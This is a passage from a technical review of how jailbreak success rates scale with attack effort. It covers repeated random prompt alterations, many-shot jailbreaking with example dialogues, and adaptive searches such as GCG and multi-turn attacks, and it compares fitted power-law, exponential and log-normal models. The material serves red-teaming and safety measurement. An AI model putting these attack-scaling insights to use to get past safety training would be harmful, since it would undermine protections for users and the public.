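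The high values from this model are also weaker evidence than they look. By about 100 alterations, the attack had typically succeeded on even the hardest of the 400 requests, and beyond that point the curve increasingly depends on a single request. The main grader, a small model called Granite Guardian, was wrong about nearly all the successes it recorded on the hardest requests.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a cleaner test because no single request accounts for more than half of the remaining failures until 5,000 alterations. The table below gives its local exponents according to two graders. For comparison, the last row gives the local exponents of a Beta curve chosen to match the first and last values in the Granite row.

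| Alterations | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite grader | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, HarmBench grader | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Barrier model, HarmBench grader | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Beta curve matched to Granite | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The measured exponent keeps rising by similar amounts, while the Beta curve rises quickly and then flattens. This difference is the best evidence for the drift. With the HarmBench grader, the barrier model also closely matches the size of the drift.

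With the Granite grader, Biroli's formula gets the direction right but overshoots. Using the fitted constants, it gives an exponent of about 1.2 at 3,000 alterations, compared with the measured 0.89. The hard tail in that data is therefore thinner than a fixed power law's, but probably thicker than the fitted log-normal's.

### Temperature and internal activations

The barrier model also predicts how success changes with temperature. Suppose a request has α = 1.81 and one of its alterations succeeds 1% of the time at temperature 1. The total barrier is then 4.6, of which 2.8 comes from the alteration. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles only the alteration's part, which cuts success to 0.06%. If the whole barrier doubled, success would drop to 0.01%.

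Biroli repeated the attack on 100 requests at four other temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 and predicted the results from the data at temperature 1. The prediction errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a rival formula in which temperature acts on the whole barrier. The fitted baseline barriers and susceptibilities stayed nearly constant, as they should if the model is correct.

The formula fails at very low temperatures, though. As T approaches zero, it predicts that nearly every alteration will fail, but the attack by Hughes and colleagues worked almost as well on Claude 3 Opus at temperature 0. At that setting, an altered prompt either works or doesn't, so its success can't be described as a smooth probability of crossing a barrier.

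If the added barrier is a property of the alteration, it should be detectable before the model starts writing. Biroli trained a linear readout on the activations (internal numerical states) of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the end of the altered prompt. On requests it was not trained on, the readout explained 69% of the variation in log success between alterations of the same request. Similar readouts on all five models explained between 19% and 76% at their best layer and nothing at the input layer, so the information appears only as the model processes the prompt.

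An intervention suggests that the readout reflects a cause of success. On 30 requests, Biroli changed the noise slightly so that the readout indicated a lower barrier, and the success rate rose from 5.6% to 16.4%. The opposite change reduced it to 2.2%, while random changes left it at about 6%.

These results support the two-barrier picture of a single attempt, but they are weaker evidence about the exponent. When each alteration gets one completion, the curve over N depends only on how the average probability p varies across requests. Baseline barriers with an exponential tail would give a fixed exponent, and they could pass the same temperature and activation tests.

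Biroli checked the shape of the spread directly and found that the distributions of the fitted α and log β values were statistically indistinguishable from bell curves. But the check left out requests with fewer than three successes, which had too little data to fit, so it tested the middle of the distribution better than the hard tail. The measured drift is more direct evidence about the tail.

### Why repeated completions are worth less

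An attacker with a fixed number of attempts could try many alterations of a request once each, or sample many completions of one altered prompt. If alterations have different chances of success, the second approach does worse. Suppose that half the alterations succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. Each new alteration then has a 5% chance of success, so 20 attempts with different alterations succeed at least once 64% of the time. Twenty completions of a single alteration succeed at least once only 44% of the time, and even unlimited completions can't raise this above 50%, because half the time the attacker has picked an alteration that never works.

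The same holds for any distribution of success probabilities. If each completion of an alteration succeeds with probability x, all M completions fail with probability (1 − x)^M. Averaged over alterations, this is at least the probability that M fresh alterations, with one completion each, all fail. The two are equal only when M = 1 or all alterations have the same x. The gap grows with the number of completions and with the variation in x between alterations.

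In the barrier model, this produces a power law within a single request. The success chances of the request's alterations have a density proportional to x^(βT−1), cut off at e^(−α). This tail makes the failure rate fall as a power of M, the number of completions, with exponent βT. The failure rate still falls exponentially with the number of fresh alterations of the same request. Completions and alterations are therefore separate budgets, and an exponent measured on one doesn't carry over to the other.

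Hughes and colleagues found a related pattern when they sent successful prompts again at temperature 0. Most of these prompts either worked repeatedly or failed repeatedly, so extra completions added little.

### Where a power law may still serve

The 2007 review *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* points out that a log-normal can look like a power law over part of its range. How much the difference matters depends on the budget. The table below compares the barrier model for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the Granite constants, with a power law that has the same level and slope at 100 alterations.

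| Failure rate after N alterations | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier model | 37% | 7% | 0.4% | 0.006% |
| Power law, exponent 0.50 | 37% | 12% | 4% | 1% |

After a tenfold increase, the two predictions differ by about five percentage points. After another tenfold increase, the power law predicts nearly nine times as many unbroken requests as the other prediction. In the actual run, 4 of the 400 requests (1%) were still unbroken after all 10,000 alterations, which falls between the two predictions.

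Evidence from larger models fits this picture, though only over short ranges. Feng and colleagues used a fixed exponent to predict success at 1,000 attempts from the first 100, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Their predictions were too low in nine of twelve combinations of attack, target and grader, including all six against GPT-4.1-mini. A rising exponent would cause errors in that direction. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also consistently too low for the models with the highest final attack success.

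These are only hints, and nobody has fitted the barrier model to a frontier model. Biroli lacked the computing power, and the terms of service of proprietary models forbid such attacks. The main results also come from one set of requests, though Biroli repeated part of the analysis on the smallest model with 200 requests from HarmBench and found bell curves again.

The drift could be much slower on better-defended models. Biroli tried six strengths of noise on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With the weakest noise, the average barrier was about twice as high as at the main setting, and the standard deviation of the barriers, σ, was about three times as large (1.60, compared with 0.54). The eventual drift is proportional to 1/σ², so it would be nearly nine times slower. If strong safety training also makes barriers higher and more varied, a power law could fit frontier models well over any budget researchers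 can realistically test.

Some requests might also have no finite barrier. When Biroli counted only successes on which both graders agreed, 43 of the 400 requests failed under all 10,000 alterations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The fit treats their barriers as too high to measure, but if some of these requests can never succeed, the curve will plateau.

For prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, a log-normal that matches the success rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 90% at 100 attempts. The measured rate was 63%, so the log-normal's prediction is even further off than the Beta formula's. There are too few figures here to refute the barrier model, but the success rates start to level off, which is the opposite of what a rising exponent would produce.

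## The case that strong attacks make failure fall exponentially

Even with Biroli's rising exponent, failures fall more slowly than exponentially. Halder and colleagues argue that an attacker can get a true exponential by adding the right text to the prompt. When they sampled many responses to a bare harmful request, the failure rate followed a power law. When they first added text designed to weaken the model's refusals, an exponential factor appeared as well:

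- without the added text, 1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−v)
- with a strong added text, 1 − ASR@N ≈ C·N^(−v)·e^(−mN)

Here v is the exponent of the power law, m is the rate of the exponential decay, and C is a constant. The fitted values of v and C can differ between the two cases. N counts responses to one fixed prompt per request and excludes the work of finding the added text. Hughes and colleagues instead changed the prompt at every attempt.

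The extra factor makes little difference until N is near 1/m, and then it dominates. With v = 0.3 and m = 0.001, the power law alone halves the failure rate between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, while the full formula cuts it by a factor of about 16,000. On logarithmic axes, the curve's steepness is v + mN, which in this example is 0.4 at 100 attempts, 1.3 at 1,000 and 10.3 at 10,000. Biroli's exponent also rises, but only with the logarithm of N.

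### Why the safest requests decide the curve

Halder and colleagues derive both formulas from one assumption about the requests the model handles most safely. Let s = 1 − p be the chance that a single response to a given request is safe. The attack's failure rate is then the average of s^N over requests.

Suppose that s gets arbitrarily close to some highest value across requests but never exceeds it. Call this value e^(−m), where m is zero or positive. Every request then has

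s = e^(−m)·(1 − ε)

where ε measures how far the request falls short of the safest ones. Raising this to the power N gives

s^N = e^(−mN)·(1 − ε)^N

The first factor is the same for every request, so it comes out of the average. This leaves the average of (1 − ε)^N, which is the integral that gives the ordinary power law, with ε in place of p.

The assumption is that, for small ε, the share of requests with a shortfall below ε is c·ε^v. After N attempts, the requests that still matter are roughly those with a shortfall below 1/N, and their share is c·N^(−v). The exact result for large N is

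1 − ASR@N ≈ c·Γ(v + 1)·N^(−v)·e^(−mN)

If the model is almost perfectly safe on some requests, the highest value of s is 1 and m = 0. The exponential factor then disappears, leaving the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues derived. If even the safest requests have some chance of an unsafe response on each attempt, m is positive. When that chance is small, m is nearly equal to it. For example, if the chance is 1%, m is about 0.01 and the curve bends at around 100 attempts.

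Schaeffer and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which all values of p between a lowest value a and a highest value b are equally common. The failure rate is then exactly

[(1 − a)^(N+1) − (1 − b)^(N+1)] / [(b − a)·(N + 1)]

With a = 0, this approaches 1/(bN), a power law with exponent 1. With a above 0, it approaches the same kind of power law multiplied by (1 − a)^N, so it decays exponentially.

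| Range of p | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 95% | 62% | 9.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 95% | 62% | 9.0% | 0.4% | 0.000005% |

The second set is the same as the first, but without the hardest 1% of requests. The two curves are nearly identical up to 100 attempts, but at 10,000 attempts the failure rates differ by a factor of about 20,000. An attack could therefore change the fall in the failure rate from a power law to an exponential by making a small group of very hard requests slightly easier.

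The theorem is undisputed, and it applies to any source of variation between cases, including the request and hidden context. The open question is whether strong attacks have some minimum chance of success on every request.

### What the experiments found

Halder and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models from two open families, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. They compared unmodified requests with requests that included text generated by one of two automated search methods, GCG or AutoDAN. Text from GCG often looks like unrelated words. Another language model, Mistral-7B, graded the responses.

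On a plot of log(−log ASR) against log N, the curves without added text were roughly straight, as a power law requires. The curves with added text bent downwards, and fitting them required the extra term −mN. According to the abstract of Halder and colleagues' paper, the main trends held for both search methods, for requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, and for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The abstract calls the agreement with the theory qualitative, meaning that the curves have the expected shapes. The theory doesn't predict m for a particular added text, so the researchers get it by fitting the curve.

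They also looked at the quantity the theorem depends on. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they plotted how the chance of a safe response varied across AdvBench requests, with and without GCG text. Adding the text changed the upper end of this distribution, which contains the requests most likely to get a safe response. This is more direct evidence than the bend alone, but the upper end is also the hardest part of the distribution to measure.

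Under attack, an OpenAI model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5 kept the power law, with a curve close to a straight line, while the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent strongly. They conclude that the change from a power law to an exponential depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. On a better-defended model, the same kind of attack text might leave some requests almost perfectly safe.

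The curve for the OpenAI model might also bend beyond the number of attempts tested. If the hardest request had p = 0.00001, the bend would only appear at around 100,000 attempts. Or the attack on that model might have been weaker to begin with. GCG needs access to a model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't provide, so an attacker has to develop the text on another model and hope that it transfers. The comparison shows that added text doesn't always produce a visible exponential, but it doesn't show whether that's because the model was strong or because the attack was weak.

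### The spin-glass model

Halder and colleagues also built a simplified model of text generation, borrowed from the physics of spin glasses (magnets whose atoms pull on each other in random, conflicting directions). Each response is a string of tokens that can take only two values. The prompt sets random weights on groups of tokens, which determine the energy of every possible string, and strings with lower energy are more likely. At low temperature, most of the probability gathers in separate clusters of similar strings. Some of the largest clusters are defined as unsafe, and an attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls generation towards them. A short added text is represented by a weak field, which leaves some prompts with almost no probability on unsafe clusters, so failures follow a power law. Failures fall exponentially when the field is strong, representing a long text, because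 every prompt then has some probability on unsafe clusters. The minimal argument requires an assumption about how safe the safest requests are, whereas in the spin-glass model this follows from the strength of the attack, which gives a reason for m to become positive as attacks get stronger. But the model has only two possible tokens, chosen to keep the mathematics manageable, so it illustrates a possible mechanism and doesn't establish that real language models work this way.

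### Why any finite set ends in an exponential

Biroli offers a simpler explanation for the exponential. Researchers always test a finite set of P requests, and the measured failure rate is then the average of P separate exponentials:

1 − ASR@N = [(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + … + (1 − p_P)^N] / P

Once the attack has almost certainly succeeded on all but the hardest of these requests, only the hardest request's term matters, and the failure rate is close to (1 − p)^N / P, where p is that request's probability of success on a single attempt. This exponential decay begins at around N = 1/p, even if the wider population of requests follows a perfect power law.

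Suppose 400 requests have single-attempt success probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on up to 0.4. They are an evenly spaced sample from a population in which every probability between 0 and 0.4 is equally common. In that population, the failure rate follows a power law with exponent 1 and never becomes exponential.

| | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 3,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
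| Failure rate, whole population | 23% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.083% | 0.025% |
| Failure rate, 400 requests | 23% | 2.4% | 0.15% | 0.013% | 0.00001% |
| Share of the 400-request failures due to the hardest request | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Up to 100 attempts, the 400 requests represent the population well. At 1,000 attempts, the hardest request, with p = 0.001, accounts for most of the remaining failures. By 10,000, the measured failure rate is about 2,000 times lower than the population's. Fitting the formula with the exponential factor to the end of this curve would give m = 0.001, which is just the hardest request's single-attempt probability. With 4,000 requests spaced evenly over the same range, the hardest would have p = 0.0001, and the curve would bend after ten times as many attempts.

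The same reasoning applies to curves without added text. Every finite set of requests has a smallest p, so every measured power law must eventually give way to exponential decay, or to a plateau if some requests can never succeed. In a finite set, the two regimes that Halder and colleagues describe therefore differ in whether the curve bends within the tested budget.

### The measured break-away

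Biroli saw this takeover on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in the run with 10,000 random alterations of each of the 400 requests. According to the Granite grader, the attack succeeded at least 90 times on every request. The hardest request therefore had a p of about 0.9% and should take over at around 111 alterations. The failure rate followed the barrier model at first, then departed from it as the local exponent jumped from about 2 to about 100. A single request with p = 0.009 would give an exponent of about 90 at 10,000 alterations, so one request could explain a jump of this size.

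The stricter HarmBench grader, applied to the same responses, found no successes on five of the requests. In the fitted barrier model, the exponential takes over at about 20,000 alterations, beyond the end of the run. So whether the exponential appears within a given budget can depend on the grader, even with the same model and attack.

Biroli then drew 300 random subsets of the requests at each subset size and tracked each subset's failure rate. Small subsets departed from the trend early, when their hardest request began to dominate the failure rate. Larger subsets departed from it at larger N, as the finite-set explanation predicts.

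This result is weaker evidence against Halder and colleagues than it may seem. A small subset will usually miss the hardest requests in the full set, so its curve breaks away early whether or not the wider population has a minimum p above zero. The subsets show that a limited number of requests can produce an exponential bend, but not that it produced the bends in the Llama and OLMo data, which Biroli did not reanalyse.

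### A bend that appears only under attack

The bend in those data appeared only with the added text. The finite-set explanation can account for this even though the set of requests didn't change, because the added text raises the chance of success on each request, including the hardest one, and so the bend comes after fewer attempts. Suppose the hardest request has p = 0.00001 without the text and p = 0.01 with it. Without the text, the curve would bend at around 100,000 attempts, so in a test with 10,000 attempts it would still look like a power law. With the text, it would bend at around 100 attempts, well within the range of the test.

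Both accounts can therefore explain why bends are more visible with stronger attacks and weaker models, and both are consistent with Llama 3 8B's departure from the power law under random alterations. In each case, the success probability of the hardest tested request sets the final rate of decay.

The failure rate at which the curve bends is more informative. In the 400-request example, the hardest request accounts for half of the remaining failures only when the failure rate has dropped to about 0.25%, or one request in 400. If a curve based on 400 requests turned exponential while 20% of attacks were still failing, dozens of requests would have to be contributing, so a single hard request couldn't be the cause. A real minimum p shared by many requests would explain such a curve.

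A narrow spread of difficulty might also make the local exponent rise. The barrier model with Biroli's constants for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has no minimum p, even in an unlimited population, but its local exponent rises from about 0.5 at 10 alterations to 2.4 at 100 because most requests are similarly difficult. The formula v + mN can match both values exactly. The two diverge only at larger budgets. At 1,000 alterations, the barrier model gives an exponent of about 6.6, while the formula gives about 22. An early rise in the exponent over a short range therefore doesn't prove that failure has begun to fall exponentially.

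Each account is also incomplete. Halder and colleagues can explain why a stronger attack would change the law for the whole population, but a fitted m above zero doesn't show that the attack has changed it. The finite-set argument holds for any attack with independent attempts, but it doesn't predict how much a given text will help on the hardest requests. The barrier model can't predict this either, because Biroli restricts it to alterations drawn at random and excludes methods such as GCG and AutoDAN, which build their text step by step.

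### Whether m shrinks as the set grows

The two explanations can predict exactly the same curve for the requests that researchers have tested, but they make different predictions about requests outside that set. An attacker who wants answers to 400 particular requests will eventually see failures fall exponentially under either explanation. But someone who uses those 400 requests to predict success on others needs to know whether harder ones exist.

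Measuring m on larger and larger sets drawn from the same source, with the same added-text method, model and grader, would test whether strong attacks give every request a minimum chance of success. If they do, m should fall at first, as the sets include harder requests, and then level off above zero. Otherwise, it should keep shrinking towards zero.

How fast m should shrink as requests are added depends on the hard tail. If the population follows a power law with exponent v, the hardest of P requests typically has a p proportional to P^(−1/v), and m should fall at the same rate. Ten times as many requests would then cut m to a tenth if v = 1, and to a hundredth if v = 0.5. The researchers could easily distinguish this from a constant m if they sampled enough responses to measure the smaller values.

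Under Biroli's log-normal distribution, the difference would be much harder to see. Going from 400 to 4,000 requests would cut m by about two thirds with the spread fitted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but by only about 30% with the narrower spread for the 3B model. Strong attacks may make requests more alike, as stronger noise did in Biroli's tests, so m could look nearly constant under the attacks where its behaviour matters most. To see the difference, researchers would need to increase the number of requests by a factor of 100 or more, or find direct evidence about the spread of the hardest requests.

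Grading errors could also produce a false minimum. If a grader wrongly marks 0.3% of safe responses as successes, every request appears to have a p of at least 0.003. The measured m can't fall below about 0.003, however many requests the researchers add, and the curve will bend by about the 330th attempt.

This problem affects Biroli's data too. Biroli's best estimate of the Granite grader's error rate on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was about 0.3%, assuming the rate was the same for every request. But on the 20 hardest requests, where nearly all the recorded successes were false, the error rate was about 1.4% of responses. The exponential fall that Biroli measured on this model therefore mostly reflects how often the grader makes mistakes on the hardest requests. To test m, people would need to check the apparent successes on those requests, both with and without the added text, because unusual text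 might make the grader err more often.

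## How success grows with the number of examples in the prompt

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker uses one long prompt instead of many short ones, filling it with example dialogues, called shots, and putting the real request at the end. The attack became practical when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by April 2024.

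As an attacker adds examples to the prompt, the logarithm of a harmful reply's probability follows a smooth power law, but the success rate can stay near zero over many examples and then climb quickly.

### Results on Claude 2.0

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) ran most of the tests in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* on Claude 2.0, which Anthropic has since replaced many times. The attack had no effect with five examples in the prompt but worked consistently with 256. The table gives the share of harmful replies for four kinds of request, and an average calculated from those four figures.

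| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% | 59.2% |

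At 205 shots, 27% to 61% of attacks on these requests still failed, so "consistently" overstates the result. The grader was about 98% accurate, so the rates below 2% could be grading errors. The attack was stronger on yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. With more than 128 shots, all five models tested on these questions, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, gave the harmful answer nearly every time.

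Part of the team repeated the experiment on HarmBench with separately written code. With 128 shots, the attack worked on 31% of requests, compared with 2% on Claude 2.0 for the best earlier attack in that benchmark.

### Results on newer models

The evidence on recent models is mixed. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) found that a few harmful examples in a plain question-and-answer format never worked on GPT-5.4. A few examples also had no effect on Claude 2.0, so the GPT-5.4 result doesn't show what hundreds would do.

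Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* that attacks on several models accepting both images and text succeed more often as the number of harmful examples in the prompt rises.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), unmodified models also gave more harmful replies as the number of shots rose from 0 to 256. The paper warns that a model may simply echo harmful text from the prompt, which some graders count as a success.

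### The fitted law

Anil and colleagues fitted this formula:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of shots, and P is the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful reply that the researchers prepared in advance. E is the average over requests and sets of examples. A lower value means a more effective attack.

- C sets the height of the curve. With one shot, the formula gives C + K.
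- The exponent a sets how fast examples help. Each doubling of n divides the part above K by 2^a.
- K is the value that remains however many examples the attacker adds.

The formula gives a straight line on log-log axes if K is zero, and the line flattens if K is positive. In these tests, safety training mainly raised the line and left its slope unchanged.

The formula fails at n = 0, where the first term is infinite, so Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded power law, C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−a) + K. It equals C + K with no examples and approaches an ordinary power law when n is much larger than the constant n₀. It fitted the results for small numbers of examples better, though this may be partly because it has an extra constant.

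Researchers can calculate log-probabilities from the model's word probabilities without waiting for a harmful reply, so they can measure progress even when the attack would work only once in a million attempts.

But an attack can succeed with many different replies, so its success rate can be far higher than P, the probability of one particular reply. For full replies to harmful requests, the plotted values of −log P lay between about 400 and 560, and even 400 means a probability of around 10^(−174). Yet at 64 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to between 14% and 37% of these requests. On a yes-or-no question, by contrast, the harmful reply is a single word, so P is the success probability.

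### How a smooth law can look like a sudden take-off

For a single yes-or-no question with invented constants C = 20, a = 0.5 and K = 0, every fourfold increase in the number of shots halves −log P.

| Shots | −log P | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 16 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 64 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 256 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 1,024 | 0.625 | 54% |

The middle column falls in regular steps, but the success rate seems to start rising sharply somewhere after 16 shots. Going from 4 to 16 shots multiplies the success rate by about 150 but adds less than one percentage point, while going from 256 to 1,024 less than doubles it but adds 25 points.

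A tester who sampled 100 replies at 16 shots would see no successes about half the time and might conclude that the model was immune, even though the log-probability would already have shown the trend. Success rises much more gradually at the top of the curve, reaching 50% at about 830 shots and 90% at about 36,000.

### Why averaging log-probabilities does not give a success rate

Converting an average of log-probabilities back into a probability gives the geometric mean of P, which is never higher than the ordinary average. The two are equal only if P is the same for every request. For example, if one request has P = 50% and another has P = 0.0001%, the average success rate is 25%, but the geometric mean is 0.07%.

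Different success curves can therefore produce the same law. Suppose half the questions have C = 10 and the other half have C = 30, with the same exponent as before. The average of −log P still follows 20·n^(−0.5), but the average success rates at the five budgets in the table become 0.3%, 4%, 16%, 34% and 56%. The rate at four shots is about 70 times the rate for identical questions. The take-off also looks more gradual, because the attack starts working on the easier questions first.

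Very hard requests strongly affect the average of the logarithms. Raising one request's P from 0.0001% to 0.1% lowers its −log P by 6.9 but barely changes the success rate. The fitted line can therefore fall steadily because of requests on which the attack still almost never succeeds.

The success rates on Claude 2.0 follow a similar formula, though the law for log-probabilities doesn't imply that they should. In their study of repeated attempts, Hughes and colleagues took the logarithm after averaging and fitted a power law to −log(ASR). A power law of this form through the Claude 2.0 averages at 16 and 205 shots has an exponent of 0.79. It predicts success rates of 10.5%, 27% and 47% at 32, 64 and 128 shots, close to the measured 10.5%, 28.7% and 46.1%. A logistic curve in log n through the same two points predicts only 6%, 17% and 40%. The power law fits closely, but the evidence is five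 points on one old model.

### In-context learning as the mechanism

Anil and colleagues attribute the attack's success to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, a few English words with their French translations can get a model to translate the next word.

Results on harmless tasks support this explanation. The model underlying Claude 2.0 followed the same kind of power law on six sets of ordinary questions, including trivia and logic problems. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had larger exponents under attack, as expected if larger models learn faster from examples.

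The effect of model size is less certain than it sounds, however. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same exponent for every size fitted two harmless datasets well, but it didn't work for the psychopathy questions.

Howe and colleagues were unsure whether the examples themselves make these attacks work. In the Claude 2.0 tests, only the number of examples changed, so differences between models can't explain the rise in success. Prompt length alone can't explain it either, because prompts filled with examples about discrimination failed to elicit harmful replies about deception.

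To show how a power law could arise, the team analysed a simplified model of attention, the operation that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. It has three steps:

1. The model condenses each example into a list of numbers.
2. Attention averages the n lists.
3. The rest of the model uses this average to answer the final request.

The variance of the average over n examples is proportional to 1/n. The effects of small errors in opposite directions cancel in the expected success rate, except for a term that comes from the curve's bend and is proportional to the variance. The expected success rate is therefore approximately its limit for large n plus a constant divided by n.

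The distance from the limit follows a power law with an exponent of 1. A very simple mechanism can therefore produce a power law, but this one gives every model the same exponent, while the team measured different exponents for different models. Extra examples only make the average more accurate, so the limit can be well below 100%.

### Examples as evidence

Zhang and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which examples build up like evidence. They treat a model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode. Each harmful example raises the log-odds of the harmful mode by some amount g, so after n examples

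log-odds = L₀ + g·n

where L₀ is the starting value, which is very negative for a safe model. This makes the probability of the harmful mode a logistic function of n. If it starts at 0.01% and g is 0.1, it reaches 1% at 46 shots, 50% at 92 and 99% at 138. Here the take-off really is sudden, and once the harmful mode is likely, the remaining probability of the safe mode falls exponentially.

Zhang and colleagues found that two clusters described the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B better than one, three or four did, which they present as evidence for two modes. But they collected those states under different kinds of prompts, so the clusters might partly reflect differences between the prompts.

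*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gives later examples less weight. The log-odds grow in proportion to n^(1−d), where d is between 0 and 1. With d = 0.5 and the same 50% point of 92 shots, success rises more gradually, from 1% at 23 shots to 99% at 207.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples, using yes-or-no questions about personality. Its predictions for unseen strengths of steering, a separate intervention on the model's internal states, had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's measured probabilities. This result doesn't show how well the formula extends to larger numbers of examples.

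Without a ceiling, this formula fits the average success rates on Claude 2.0 even worse than the logistic curve above. The mechanism could still be right, because averaging over requests with different 50% points would produce a more gradual curve.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four formulas on seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were nearly the same, between 0.160 and 0.168 of the mean probability, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. On small models trained on artificial data, a formula based on accumulating evidence best predicted the rest of the curve from its first 5%, but that data came from a mixture of hidden sources, which suits the formula. Arora and colleagues don't regard the results as proof that language models learn by accumulating evidence.

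A third proposal compares the examples to temporary harmful training. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two small open models' internal representation of a harmful request moved steadily towards the region for harmless requests as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. Chen and colleagues explain this movement with a formula that averages the examples' effects. With a fixed step size, adding similar examples would make the shift less noisy but no larger, so the formula doesn't yet explain why more examples help.

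### How this differs from repeated attempts

When attempts are independent, the chance of success on a given request stays the same from one try to the next, and a power law appears only in an average over requests that include a tail of very hard ones. Each example added to a many-shot prompt can change that chance, so a power law in log P could hold for a single request.

Averaging −log P over requests preserves the exponent if all requests share the same one. If their exponents differ, the requests with the smallest exponents make up a growing share of the average as n increases, so the line gradually flattens.

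Success at n shots can fall as n grows because each prompt length is a separate test, whereas ASR@N can't fall as N grows because it counts every earlier success. Arora and colleagues found that many models performed worse near the end of their context windows, so they left out the last 10% of the window. An attacker can also combine many examples with repeated attempts by sending a long prompt several times.

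### What K and the context window mean for a plateau

If K is zero, the law implies that P approaches 100% on every request. A positive K limits the geometric mean of P, which for one-word replies levels off at e^(−K), or 61% for K = 0.5. The success rate can level off higher than the geometric mean. For example, K = 0.69 could mean that every request levels off at 50%, or that half level off at 100% and half at 25%, which gives a success rate of 62.5%.

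For long replies, K is a poor indicator of a plateau in success. Even a model that always complied would vary its wording, so any particular reply would have a low probability and K would be large.

A small K is also hard to detect without many examples. In the worked example, raising K from 0 to 0.5 increases −log P only from 5 to 5.5 at 16 shots, but from 0.63 to 1.13 at 1,024 shots, which lowers success there from 54% to 32%.

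The context window limits how many shots a prompt can hold, so the curve may end before success levels off. On Claude 2.0, success was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens, at roughly 300 tokens per shot. At that length per shot, the worked example with K = 0 would give 2% success in a window of 8,000 tokens, 46% in one of 200,000 and 71% in one of a million. A model can therefore seem resistant just because its window is short. Anthropic calls shortening the window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but didn't want to take away the benefits of long prompts.

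Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, extended a fitted line to estimate how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would respond to prompts longer than the context window they used. They first estimated the log-probability at which jailbreaks begin to appear by comparing log-probabilities with judgments of actual replies. For a version of the model they had trained to resist the attack, the extended line reached that level at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the window they used. The estimate depends on the line staying straight up to five times the largest number of shots they tested, and a positive K would make the true figure higher.

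## Attacks that learn from their own failures

Many attackers use each failure to choose the next attempt. The chance of success on a given request can then change between attempts, so (1 − p)^N no longer gives the chance that all N attempts fail. If the first attempt works 1% of the time, the fiftieth might work 20% of the time if the search has made progress, or never if it is stuck.

The failure rate is still the product of 1 minus the hazard at each attempt, but the hazard can now change between attempts on the same request. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) uses @N for success within N independent attempts and ≤T for success within T turns of a conversation.

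### Three kinds of adaptive attack

Gradient search, such as the GCG method in Halder and colleagues' experiments, adds a string to the prompt and uses the model's internals to calculate which small changes to that string would make a harmful reply more likely. It keeps the best change and repeats. If the attacker then stops changing the string and samples many responses, those attempts are independent again.

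In another kind of attack, a language model reads the target's reply, and often a grader's score, then rewrites the attack prompt. It can revise one prompt repeatedly, or build a tree by trying several revisions at each level and continuing from the most promising ones. A tree's budget can be measured by its depth or its total number of queries, and the curve of attack success can differ between the two. If the number of branches doubles at every level, the hazard per level roughly doubles, even if no query is more likely to succeed than the first.

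In a multi-turn attack, the target also sees the earlier messages. An early partial answer might make a fuller one more likely later, and an early refusal might make later refusals more likely.

### How the hazard shapes the curve

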